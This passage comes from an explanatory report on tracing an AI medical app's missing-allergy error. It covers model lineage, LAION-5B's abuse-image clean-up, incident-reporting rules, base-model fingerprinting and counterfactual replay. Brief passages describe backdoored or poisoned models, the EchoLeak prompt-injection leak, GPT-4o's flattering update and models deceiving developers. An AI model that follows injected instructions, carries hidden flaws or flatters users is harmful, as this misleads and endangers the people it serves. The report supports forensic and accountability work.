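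### What a signature can't explain

If the clinic's copy of the model has the same hash as the one the app maker signed, the file wasn't tampered with or damaged in transit. The match doesn't explain the missing allergy, since an exact copy of a bad model also passes the check.

A valid signature also doesn't show how the signer made the file. With much ordinary software, a sceptic can check this by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because small differences in rounding and in the order of calculations add up over millions of steps. Two runs with the same data and settings therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing. They also describe an attacker who breaks into a developer's computers and trains a hidden flaw into a model. The model would still come with valid attestations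 (signed, checkable statements about how someone made it), because the legitimate system signed them. A company may also sign a false statement in good faith, for example if an employee loads the wrong version of the hospital notes.

Their most practical suggestion is to split the work into parts. Cleaning data, converting files and compressing a finished model can give the same result every time, so an outsider can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training would then depend on trust. In the penicillin case, an expert with access to the raw hospital notes could confirm that the declared cleaning steps yield exactly the file the app maker says it trained on, and then look for the stock line in it. Researchers are also working on chips that sign a statement of what they ran, and on statistical checks of whether a repeated training run is close enough to the original. According to Cesarano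 and Monperrus, neither yet works for the largest models.

### The decisions a record must also hold

Training usually produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and someone has to choose which one to release. Suppose one checkpoint writes fluent summaries but omits a patient's allergy in 3% of test conversations, while another is clumsier but omits one in only 1%. A company that tolerates omissions in up to 5% of conversations could release the fluent checkpoint, but a company with a 2% limit could not. The data and training are the same in both cases, so a record of only those would leave out the choice of checkpoint, which mattered most to the patient.

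For this reason Cesarano and Monperrus want the lineage graph to include policy decisions as items in their own right. Ojewale and colleagues likewise want approvals and exceptions in the same log as the technical events. Between them, the two papers suggest recording at least the following:

- who approved the start of training, and when
- any exception to the rules for a data source, with the reason for it
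- the policies for filtering the data
- the safety thresholds and tests a model had to pass, and any later change to them
- why the company chose this checkpoint over the others
- the limitations that the company knew of when it approved the release
- the uses it approved, and who later extended them.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need with an imaginary assistant that drafts doctors' visit notes. Some months after launch, a hospital's safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up. The office needs to know which version and prompts were in use, how often doctors accepted the drafts with few changes, and what assessment preceded the assistant's expansion beyond a small trial. They argue that in many real organisations this information is scattered across suppliers' documents, configuration files and emails.

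The paper also provides working software for such a log, which shows that keeping one is technically feasible, but not whether employees would write down their real reasons. There is little evidence from practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for overseeing AI systems in use. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The tools rarely connected a model's lineage with evidence of its behaviour in use and with the people accountable for it.

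### LAION-5B

The best-known attempt to trace a fault forward began with LAION-5B, the dataset whose datasheet appears above. LAION, a German nonprofit, built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The dataset contains about 5.85 billion captions with links to images, but not the images themselves. In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported finding hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse through these links in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel mainly compared fingerprints of the images with those that child protection organisations keep. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that this let the researchers identify the material without looking at it.

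LAION took the dataset down on 19 December and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It later complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist only a day before they were published (LAION, 2024). The clean-up took eight months. LAION matched its links against more than 16 million hashes, or digital fingerprints, from British and Canadian child protection groups, along with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Thiel's report had identified. LAION could do this without opening any links because it had already computed a hash of every image in early 2023, to stop people from slipping false images into the dataset.

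In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version named Re-LAION-5B. Anyone with an old copy can compare the two and delete whatever is missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time. LAION also published a filtering threshold and the reason for it, which is the sort of record that Cesarano and Monperrus ask for. It removed images with suspicious captions if a classifier scored them above 0.95 for unsafe content, saying that the confirmed matches all scored at least that high. But its own log mentions 92 of Thiel's samples that scored lower, which seems inconsistent with this reason. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because LAION published both the reason and the log.

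LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to known abuse images, because many of them no longer work. But a link that was dead by December 2023 may well have worked when a developer downloaded the images in 2022, so someone tracing an older model cannot discount the dead links.

#### Which models had used the data

Cesarano and Monperrus note that Thiel's report recommended withdrawing models trained on the LAION-5B dataset where feasible. Nobody had a list of those models, and no software connected them to the dataset, so nobody could withdraw them automatically. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) names Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen as image generators whose developers disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B, but the first version of Imagen used an earlier and smaller dataset, LAION-400M.

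Whether the illegal images reached any particular model is also less certain than much of the commentary suggests. Developers generally used only part of LAION-5B, although IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) states that every model trained on the dataset was trained on abuse images. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training. To settle the question for one model, an investigator would need the hashes of the images its developer kept for training.

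#### What disappeared and what stayed

The most important model to disappear was Stable Diffusion 1.5. It stayed on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, for eight months after Thiel's report, and people downloaded it more than 6 million times in its last month there. Its creator, Runway, removed it on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train it, stressed that it had not released that version.

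The model and hundreds of its derivatives remained on Civitai, another sharing site. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. The forward trace therefore failed one step past the original model, although the connection had been reported in the news.

Removing a model from a website doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded, and they can upload those copies again. When Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to imitate real people, its users organised to save them. That July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face then removed some, but not all, of the models that a journalist reported to it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A site could use hashes to block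 exact copies of a withdrawn model, but compressing the file or fine-tuning the model slightly changes the hash and avoids the block.

The dataset has been just as hard to retire. *Haste Makes Waste?* (October 2026) reports training an image model on LAION-Pop, which it describes as a filtered subset of LAION-5B. Its description of the training doesn't specify whether the subset came from the original or the cleaned version, which a hash would have made clear. Older models also remain popular. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied AI-made sexual images on the forum 4chan and attributed 42.4% of one main type to Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL. Because the figure combines different models, it doesn't show how much came from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

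#### The lawsuit

A lawsuit raised the question of lineage in July 2026, when three teenagers in Tennessee added Stability AI as a defendant. They had already sued Elon Musk's AI company over sexual images of them that a man had made with AI. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports their allegation that an app on the man's phone relied on Stability AI's models. Stability AI replied that safety is a top priority and that it has robust safeguards.

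To support the allegation, the plaintiffs will have to trace the app to a particular model. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, they also allege that Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included abuse images. That release came in August 2022, well over a year before Thiel's report, so the plaintiffs will need earlier evidence of what the company knew.

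The dispute also concerns Stability AI's filtering of explicit images. The company removed them from the training data for version 2, and many users complained. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) infers that the company resumed training on such images for SDXL, but SDXL's technical report gives no details. The plaintiffs contend that the company relaxed its safeguards for profit. A dated record of who decided what to filter, and why, could help either side.

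### Revealing dependencies without revealing secrets

Documentation on the sharing sites is still too patchy to prevent another case like this. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of Hugging Face in which Jiang and colleagues found that information on models' origins was often incomplete and rarely signed. Large developers can be just as vague. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) quotes the model card of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which describes the training material as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". This description is too general for anyone to check whether the model was trained on a withdrawn dataset.

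Cesarano and Monperrus propose that companies exchange lineage attestations, which are signed statements that identify what a model depends on but omit details competitors would want. For instance, an upstream developer might attest that a model contains nothing from the original LAION-5B, without disclosing what it used instead.

Cryptography can make some of these statements checkable. A developer could build a Merkle tree by hashing every item on its list of training data, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until a single hash remains. It would publish only that final hash when it released the model. If a court later asked about one image, the developer could prove that the image was on the list by revealing its entry and one hash for each level of the tree. For a list as long as LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion entries, the proof would take 33 hashes and keep the other entries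 secret. Proving that an image was absent takes a more elaborate design. Either proof would cover only the list, so the court would still have to trust that the developer trained on what was in it.

Companies lack a common format for exchanging such statements routinely. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the main existing systems for software attestations, SLSA and in-toto, assume that each item has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result. Neither assumption holds for a merged or fine-tuned model. Companies would also have to agree on who attests to what, in how much detail, and who may read the statements.

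The larger obstacle is that upstream developers have reasons to refuse. They worry about rivals and lawsuits, and some have licensed data on terms that forbid them to disclose it. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that regulators or customers will have to insist. A large hospital group could probably demand an attestation before buying an app, but the small company that makes the app has much less leverage over the developer of its base model and can't pass on information it never received.

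## Securing the evidence and identifying the model after a failure

Lineage records describe how companies made a model, but not what it did during one patient's visit. Evidence of that can disappear within seconds or weeks. In the penicillin case, the clinic may first learn of the missing allergy when the hospital calls, and the clinic will want the app maker to fix the problem the same day. Changing the system prompt might protect the next patient, but it destroys part of the evidence unless someone copies the old prompt first.

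### What to save first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, adapt a rule from ordinary computer forensics: start with whatever will disappear soonest. They rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly each decays. The working memory of the chips that run the model comes first, but the next request may overwrite it, and investigators can rarely recover it afterwards. Training data and lineage come last because they can survive for years. For the clinic's app, the ranking suggests saving things in roughly this order:

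1. The complete input, exactly as the model received it: the transcript of the visit, the system prompt and any documents the app retrieved. The app puts these together for each request and may not keep the result.
2. Any tool calls (requests the model made to other software, such as a search of the patient's records) and the replies.
3. The output, both as the model produced it and as the doctor saw it, in case the app shortened it in between.
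4. The settings, the exact model version, the time and the request's identification number. One important setting is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words.
5. The app's configuration and any database it searches, before anyone updates them.
6. The fine-tuned model and the hospital notes behind it.
7. The upstream developer's own logs, the base model's weights and the training records, which only the developer can save.

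On the first day, the app maker should write to the upstream developer about the last item, because the developer may already be deleting its logs on a schedule. Each copy needs a hash, a date and a chain of custody, which is a list of everyone who has handled it. Otherwise, an opponent can easily suggest that someone edited the system prompt after the injury.

The patient can save very little of this evidence herself, but her lawyer can write to all three companies and ask them to keep it. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant evidence, and such a letter makes it hard for the company to deny that it expected one.

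Doctors can't be expected to run a technical investigation. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review modelled on the meetings where surgeons discuss deaths and complications. Clinicians would write down the tool's input and output, what a safe answer would have been and what they did next. Investigators would look for the model version and the logs. If these are missing, the reviewers would record that as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness in the institution's own controls. Insurers could add some pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises them to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

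### Short-lived logs and silent updates

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detects a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. A medical app maker has good privacy reasons to want this, but its own logs may then be the only record of a patient's visit.

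Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and keep logs longer from the start where mistakes could be severe. One drawback is that thieves could steal a large store of recorded medical visits. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months, but these duties are among the postponed high-risk rules.

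Even complete logs may come from a model that no longer exists. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. The company withdrew the update within days.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated statement that ties an output to the version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. No law yet defines such a statement. Until developers offer it, an app maker can request a dated version of a model, if the API has one, and log the version name returned with each answer, but it still has to trust that the name is accurate.

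Old outputs can at least show that the model has changed. *You've Changed* (2025) compares statistical features of two collections of text to judge whether the same model wrote both. An investigator might use this method to show that today's model differs from the one the clinic used. That wouldn't bring the old model back, but the court would know not to rely on tests of the new one.

### Sorting the possible causes

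Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software, but it suits the clinic's app well enough. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors are development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and other tools.
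- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a document with false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The term doesn't imply that the model has a humanlike mind.

If the patient's words are in the transcript but her allergy isn't in the summary, the mistake looks like an observation error, and the stock line in the hospital notes would be a system factor behind it. If the microphone failed to pick up the word "penicillin", that would be a contextual factor, and the model could not have included the allergy. The saved transcript could quickly show which happened and spare the upstream developer an unnecessary investigation.

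The framework also matches records to causes. User inputs and tool errors mainly reveal contextual factors, while change logs reveal system factors. Reasoning traces, the working some models write out before answering, can help identify causes in all three groups, although they don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report include the exact version, non-sensitive settings and redacted logs. Developers would keep the full logs and training documents for investigators who ask, and give them secure access to the model after a severe incident.

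Their example of what happens without such access is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem. Public notices describe the attack but leave out the logs and the design of Copilot's filters, so outsiders can't tell exactly why the attack worked or whether the fix was adequate.

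### What different levels of access allow

The forensic process model in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's paper has four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. What an investigator can do in each phase depends on their access to the system. They call access white-box if the investigator has the model's internals and training history, grey-box if the investigator has the application's logs and settings, and black-box if the investigator sees only inputs and outputs. The table applies these levels to the penicillin case.

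| Access | Who usually has it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box): weights, training data, training records | Upstream developer, for the base model | Which version ran, whether its weights match a known copy, and which training examples may have contributed | How far to trust methods that are approximate for large models and hard for outsiders to repeat |
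| Partial (grey-box): logs, prompts, retrieved documents, settings | App maker | Whether the allergy reached the model, whether the app removed it afterwards, and whether a different prompt prevents the omission | Whether the weakness came from the base model's training |
| None (black-box): inputs and outputs only | The patient's expert, or a regulator at first | That the app omits allergies, and how often | Whether the model under test is the one that failed, and whether the model or the prompt is to blame |

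Real access is often a mixture. An app maker that downloads an open model has its weights but not its training data, for example.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces this with high confidence to poisoned fine-tuning data. The firm can show that a corrupted document in its database doesn't explain the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has only outputs and learns that the model has since changed, so it can reach only a low-confidence conclusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their process as a first framework that nobody has yet tested on a body of real investigations.

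The ranking of investigators by access doesn't account for their independence. The investigator with the best access is usually the upstream developer, which also has the most to lose from finding that its training was at fault. A court might reasonably trust a medium-confidence finding from a neutral expert more than a high-confidence one from the developer, unless the expert can check the developer's work.

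### Who must report an incident

A duty to report can get an incident recorded while the evidence is fresh. The main reporting rules in the EU and California apply to different companies.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | A serious incident with at least a reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
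| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 15 days for serious harm to health, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery |

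The deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act are outer limits, and a provider must report sooner if it establishes the link between its system and the incident sooner. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, so a patient's hospitalization would probably qualify. Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the app counts as a medical device, however, Article 73 as adopted in 2024 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and physical injuries fall under the separate reporting system for medical devices.

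California's triggers are much narrower. They cover unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A forgotten allergy fits none of these. If one of these incidents poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so an injured person can't use that law to get a copy.

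A downstream firm's report doesn't automatically reach the model's developer. Once the high-risk rules apply, a clinic that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the app maker, as the system's provider, and the authorities. Under Article 73, the app maker must then report to a national authority, but it doesn't have to tell the model's developer. Developers that sign the safety part of the Code of Practice promise to tell downstream firms how to report incidents to them, which helps only if those firms do so. In California, an app maker has no duty to report unless it has itself trained a model above the threshold, though members of the public may report critical safety incidents to the state.

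The simplest remedy is a contract in which the app maker would promise to send the upstream developer every serious incident report, and the developer would promise to preserve the relevant logs when one arrives. This works only if the app maker knows whose model it is using.

### Finding an undisclosed base model

An investigator should start with the app maker's contracts, its cloud bills and its list of subcontractors that handle personal data, any of which may name the model's supplier. If the app uses an API, the supplier's billing records and logs are better evidence than any test.

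#### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model named Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from another company's model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing the tool's internet traffic through a program that displayed each request. Fynn saw a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results.

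Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder said it had been a mistake to leave it out. Moonshot said in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership with a hosting company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor chose it after testing candidates on several qualities, including how well they predicted Cursor's own code.

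Nobody in this case was trying to trace an injury, but someone who was might have found it harder to identify the model. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, the previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. A neutral model name would also have hidden the connection.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing power as the original model's training did, or nine times the EU's indicative threshold of one third of that amount. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model in the EU, Cursor would probably have to publish a training summary that names Kimi K2.5.

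#### With a copy of the model

Someone who has the model's files should look at the configuration file, which tells other software how to load the model. It lists features such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and sometimes shows which model this one was built from. For example, the file for rockchatbot, a chatbot on Hugging Face, still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small.

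Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 models on Hugging Face. More than half of the fields for a model's licence and for how its maker had reused an earlier model were empty. Their software predicted a model's general type with 97.7% accuracy from the names of the entries in its configuration file and the tags on its page. Knowing the type narrows the search, but thousands of models can share a type, and anyone can edit the configuration file.

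Weights are much harder to disguise. Two developers who train separately start from different random numbers, so their models' weights should line up no better than chance, while fine-tuning usually changes the original weights only slightly. One common measure is cosine similarity. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the corresponding weights of two models with the same layout, then

similarity = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²).

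The cosine similarity of two models' weights is 1 if the weights are identical and usually near 0 if the models are unrelated. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested this and other measures on 52 pairs of small models, 30 of them a parent and its descendant. Cosine similarity was higher for every descendant than for any unrelated model, even though pruning had removed up to 70% of some descendants' weights. Another weight-based measure also separated the two groups completely on simple networks but was much less reliable on language models.

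Six of the 22 pairs that the study counted as unrelated involved distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. The new model does not copy the original's weights, so comparing the two sets of weights should show no link. But it may well pick up a tendency to leave out allergies from the original, and an injured person would still want to know where that tendency came from.

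More drastic changes don't necessarily hide which model another was derived from. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes an experiment on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers replaced its tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens, and trained it on another 12 billion tokens. Their method still matched the modified model to the original. They also found that adding random noise would ruin the model before it hid the match.

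*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a different method, which measures a pattern inside the model associated with refusing requests. It reports that the method assigned all 76 modified models to the correct one of six base families, but the correct family was always among the six. In a real investigation, the true base may not be on the list, and a method that picks the closest candidate will then give a wrong answer.

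#### From outputs alone

The patient's expert will usually have only the app's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that methods that identify a model from its outputs are less reliable than those that examine its internals, because outputs vary more from one attempt to the next.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) sends the app's model and the suspected base the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. The suspected base counts as a match only if it agrees with the app's model significantly more often than each of several control models that have no connection to the app. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, this method found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2.5's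 trillion.

The second figure is precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, which is easy to confuse with accuracy on unrelated models. Suppose a test reports 100 matches and 90 are correct. The ten errors amount to a false-match rate of 1.1% if the test examined 900 unrelated pairs, but only 0.1% if it examined 9,900. Precision is 90% in both cases, so a court should ask for the false-match rate as well.

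Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, report a false-positive rate near zero in a test on 463 models with further training and 230 compressed ones, while detecting most descendants. The few descendants they missed had generally become much worse at ordinary tasks. Their method needs full access to the suspected base model, which outsiders can easily get if the model is open but cannot get if it is closed.

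Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether token counts can identify related models. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained, and models that share a tokenizer tend to give matching counts. Chen set a threshold on 12 pairs of models and classified all of them correctly. The test did less well on 12 new pairs. Only six gave usable data, because some services limited the number of requests or left out the counts, and the test recognised just two of the four related pairs among them. It made no false match, but only two of the usable pairs were unrelated, so the results are consistent with a false-match rate from zero to about 66%.

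Shared training data can also make one model look like a fine-tuned version of another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. After a correction for words that turn up regardless of the prompt, models with no known connection had an average similarity of 0.17. Fine-tuned models and their bases averaged 0.33, but models that shared only their training data averaged 0.35. Wu and colleagues also searched for the known bases of five DeepSeek models. The correct base ranked first for one model and second for the other four, each time behind a relative from the same developer. A high score may therefore lead an investigator to the right family, or to a model that was merely trained on the same text.

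#### Testing many candidates

Suppose the patient's expert has a test with a 1% false-match rate and runs it against 200 candidate models, none of which is the true base. The expected number of false matches is

200 × 0.01 = 2.

If an expert runs 200 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An expert who reported only the match and not the other 199 tests would make very weak evidence look strong.

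The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false match at or below 1%, each of the 200 candidates must pass at a level of 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The test will then miss more true matches unless the expert collects more data. Nikolić and colleagues use a somewhat less strict version, Holm–Bonferroni, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest. It divides the acceptable error rate by 200 for the strongest result, 199 for the next and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

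Neither correction accounts for shared training data. If two models resemble each other because they learned from the same text, more prompts will only make the resemblance look more significant. The controls should therefore include models with similar training data, if the expert can find any.

Testing fewer candidates also reduces false matches. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and contracts or a configuration file may narrow the list further. With five candidates left, the same test would produce 0.05 false matches on average. If one of them matches, the patient's lawyer has a good reason to ask a court for a comparison of the weights. A neutral expert could compare them and report only the similarity score, so neither company would have to show its weights to the other.

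## Separating the base model's contribution from later changes

Once investigators know which base model an app uses, they can test whether that model caused the failure. The main method is counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a recorded case with one part of the system changed to see whether the failure remains. If the penicillin allergy reappears in the summary when investigators remove the hundred-word limit from the system prompt, the limit probably contributed to the omission. If the allergy is still missing without the app maker's prompt and fine-tuning, the base model becomes a more likely cause.

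Reading the logs is an unreliable way to find the step that caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by AI agents, the best method that used a language model to read the logs found the decisive step only about 14% of the time. The system often settles on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which a diagnosis is right only if correcting the suspected step makes the agent succeed.

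### Running the replay

For the penicillin app, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Collect the patient's visit and several hundred others in which someone mentions an allergy, to see whether the omission is part of a pattern.
2. Define the failure in advance, for example "the patient states an allergy and the summary leaves it out". The people who score the summaries shouldn't know which version of the system wrote them.
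3. Run the original system unchanged, many times. If it doesn't reproduce the failure, the copy of the system may be incomplete.
4. Change one part and leave everything else alone.
5. Change the parts in every combination.
6. Compare the failure rates, with margins of error.

| Part | What to replace it with | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A plain request for a summary | The original prompt |
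| Fine-tuning | The base model as its developer released it | The same version of the base model |
| Tools and retrieved documents | Recorded replies, then corrected ones | Complete logs |
| Base model | A comparable model with the same fine-tuning | The hospital notes, and money for training |

The base model is the hardest part to test because the app can't run without one. An investigator can only replace it with another base model, and a fair test requires repeating the fine-tuning on the replacement. If the upstream developer has withdrawn the version the clinic used, even the comparison with the unmodified base model may be impossible.

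Step 5 is easy to skip because each additional part doubles the number of configurations. But Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that audits of single components miss what happens when those components are combined. They imagine an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal mental health report.

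### Random outputs and imperfect copies

The same input can produce a different summary each time. Developers often add some randomness through the temperature setting, and Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how servers group requests. A single replay therefore proves little. If an app omits allergies in 3% of summaries, one replay after a change that does nothing will make the change look like a fix 97 times out of 100.

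The remedy is to run each configuration repeatedly and compare rates. Shah's software also redraws a decision from the same model, with all else unchanged, to measure how much the outcome depends on that decision. When an agent works in many steps, redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones, so a harmless early step can look like a cause. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still reliably changes the outcome.

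Even a careful copy may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They restored each state several times from snapshots with identical hashes. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

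An investigator should compare a copy with the original log, since several copies can agree and all be wrong. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final results never changed, so it doesn't show how often a mismatch between a copy and the original would mislead a real investigation.

Exact replay is possible in some cases. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots, requires fixed weights, fixed random seeds and a server that handles one request at a time. An app maker that has downloaded an open model could arrange these conditions. An expert who tests a closed model through an API will usually get only statistical evidence and a measure of how closely the replays match the record.

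### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a note-taking app sometimes lists medications that nobody mentioned. Investigators replay recorded visits 10,000 times in each of four configurations and count the notes that list one.

| Configuration | Notes with a false medication |
|---|---|
| Base model alone, with a plain request for a note | 1.0% |
| Base model with fine-tuning | 1.2% |
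| Base model with the application's prompt | 1.4% |
| Base model with both | 3.0% |

Fine-tuning alone adds 0.2 percentage points and the prompt alone adds 0.4. If the effects simply added up, the finished app would have a rate of 1.6%. The actual rate is 3.0%, so the interaction accounts for the other 1.4 points:

3.0 − 1.2 − 1.4 + 1.0 = 1.4.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) uses the same calculation, averaged over many contexts, to study how pieces of information combine in AI systems that control robots. In the note-taking app, fine-tuning may have trained the model to expect a list of medications in a normal note, and the prompt may have included an instruction never to leave a section blank, though either might do little harm without the other.

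#### Dividing the interaction

A contractor that did the fine-tuning could truthfully say that its work added only 0.2 points to the base model's rate. The app maker could also truthfully say that removing the fine-tuning from the finished app would cut the rate from 3.0% to 1.4%, a fall of 1.6 points. The figures differ because only the second includes the interaction between the fine-tuning and the app's other changes.

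A common compromise is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could have been added. With two parts there are only two orders:

- fine-tuning: (0.2 + 1.6) / 2 = 0.9 points
- prompt: (0.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.1 points

This gives each part its separate effect plus half of the interaction, or 0.7 points. According to *Compositional RL* (2026), the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable parts must get equal shares, a part that never changes the result must get nothing, and the shares must stay consistent when such problems are combined.

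These conditions are reasonable, but they don't make the equal split a fact about the software. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) gives a real example from AI search agents. Training one model's reasoning role added 0.1 points to its score when tested alone, but the role received a Shapley share of 10.3 points because it worked well with other trained roles. *CO-GRAFT* concludes that this share can't be interpreted separately from the decision-making role. An expert should therefore report the 1.4-point interaction before dividing it.

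If the app maker both wrote the prompt and did the fine-tuning, the division between them matters much less, since its changes together added 2.0 points. The app maker might still argue that another base model would have handled the same changes safely. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents, and found that the interference between components reversed when the model had 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. The investigators would have to repeat all four configurations on another base model to settle the app maker's argument.

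#### Chance

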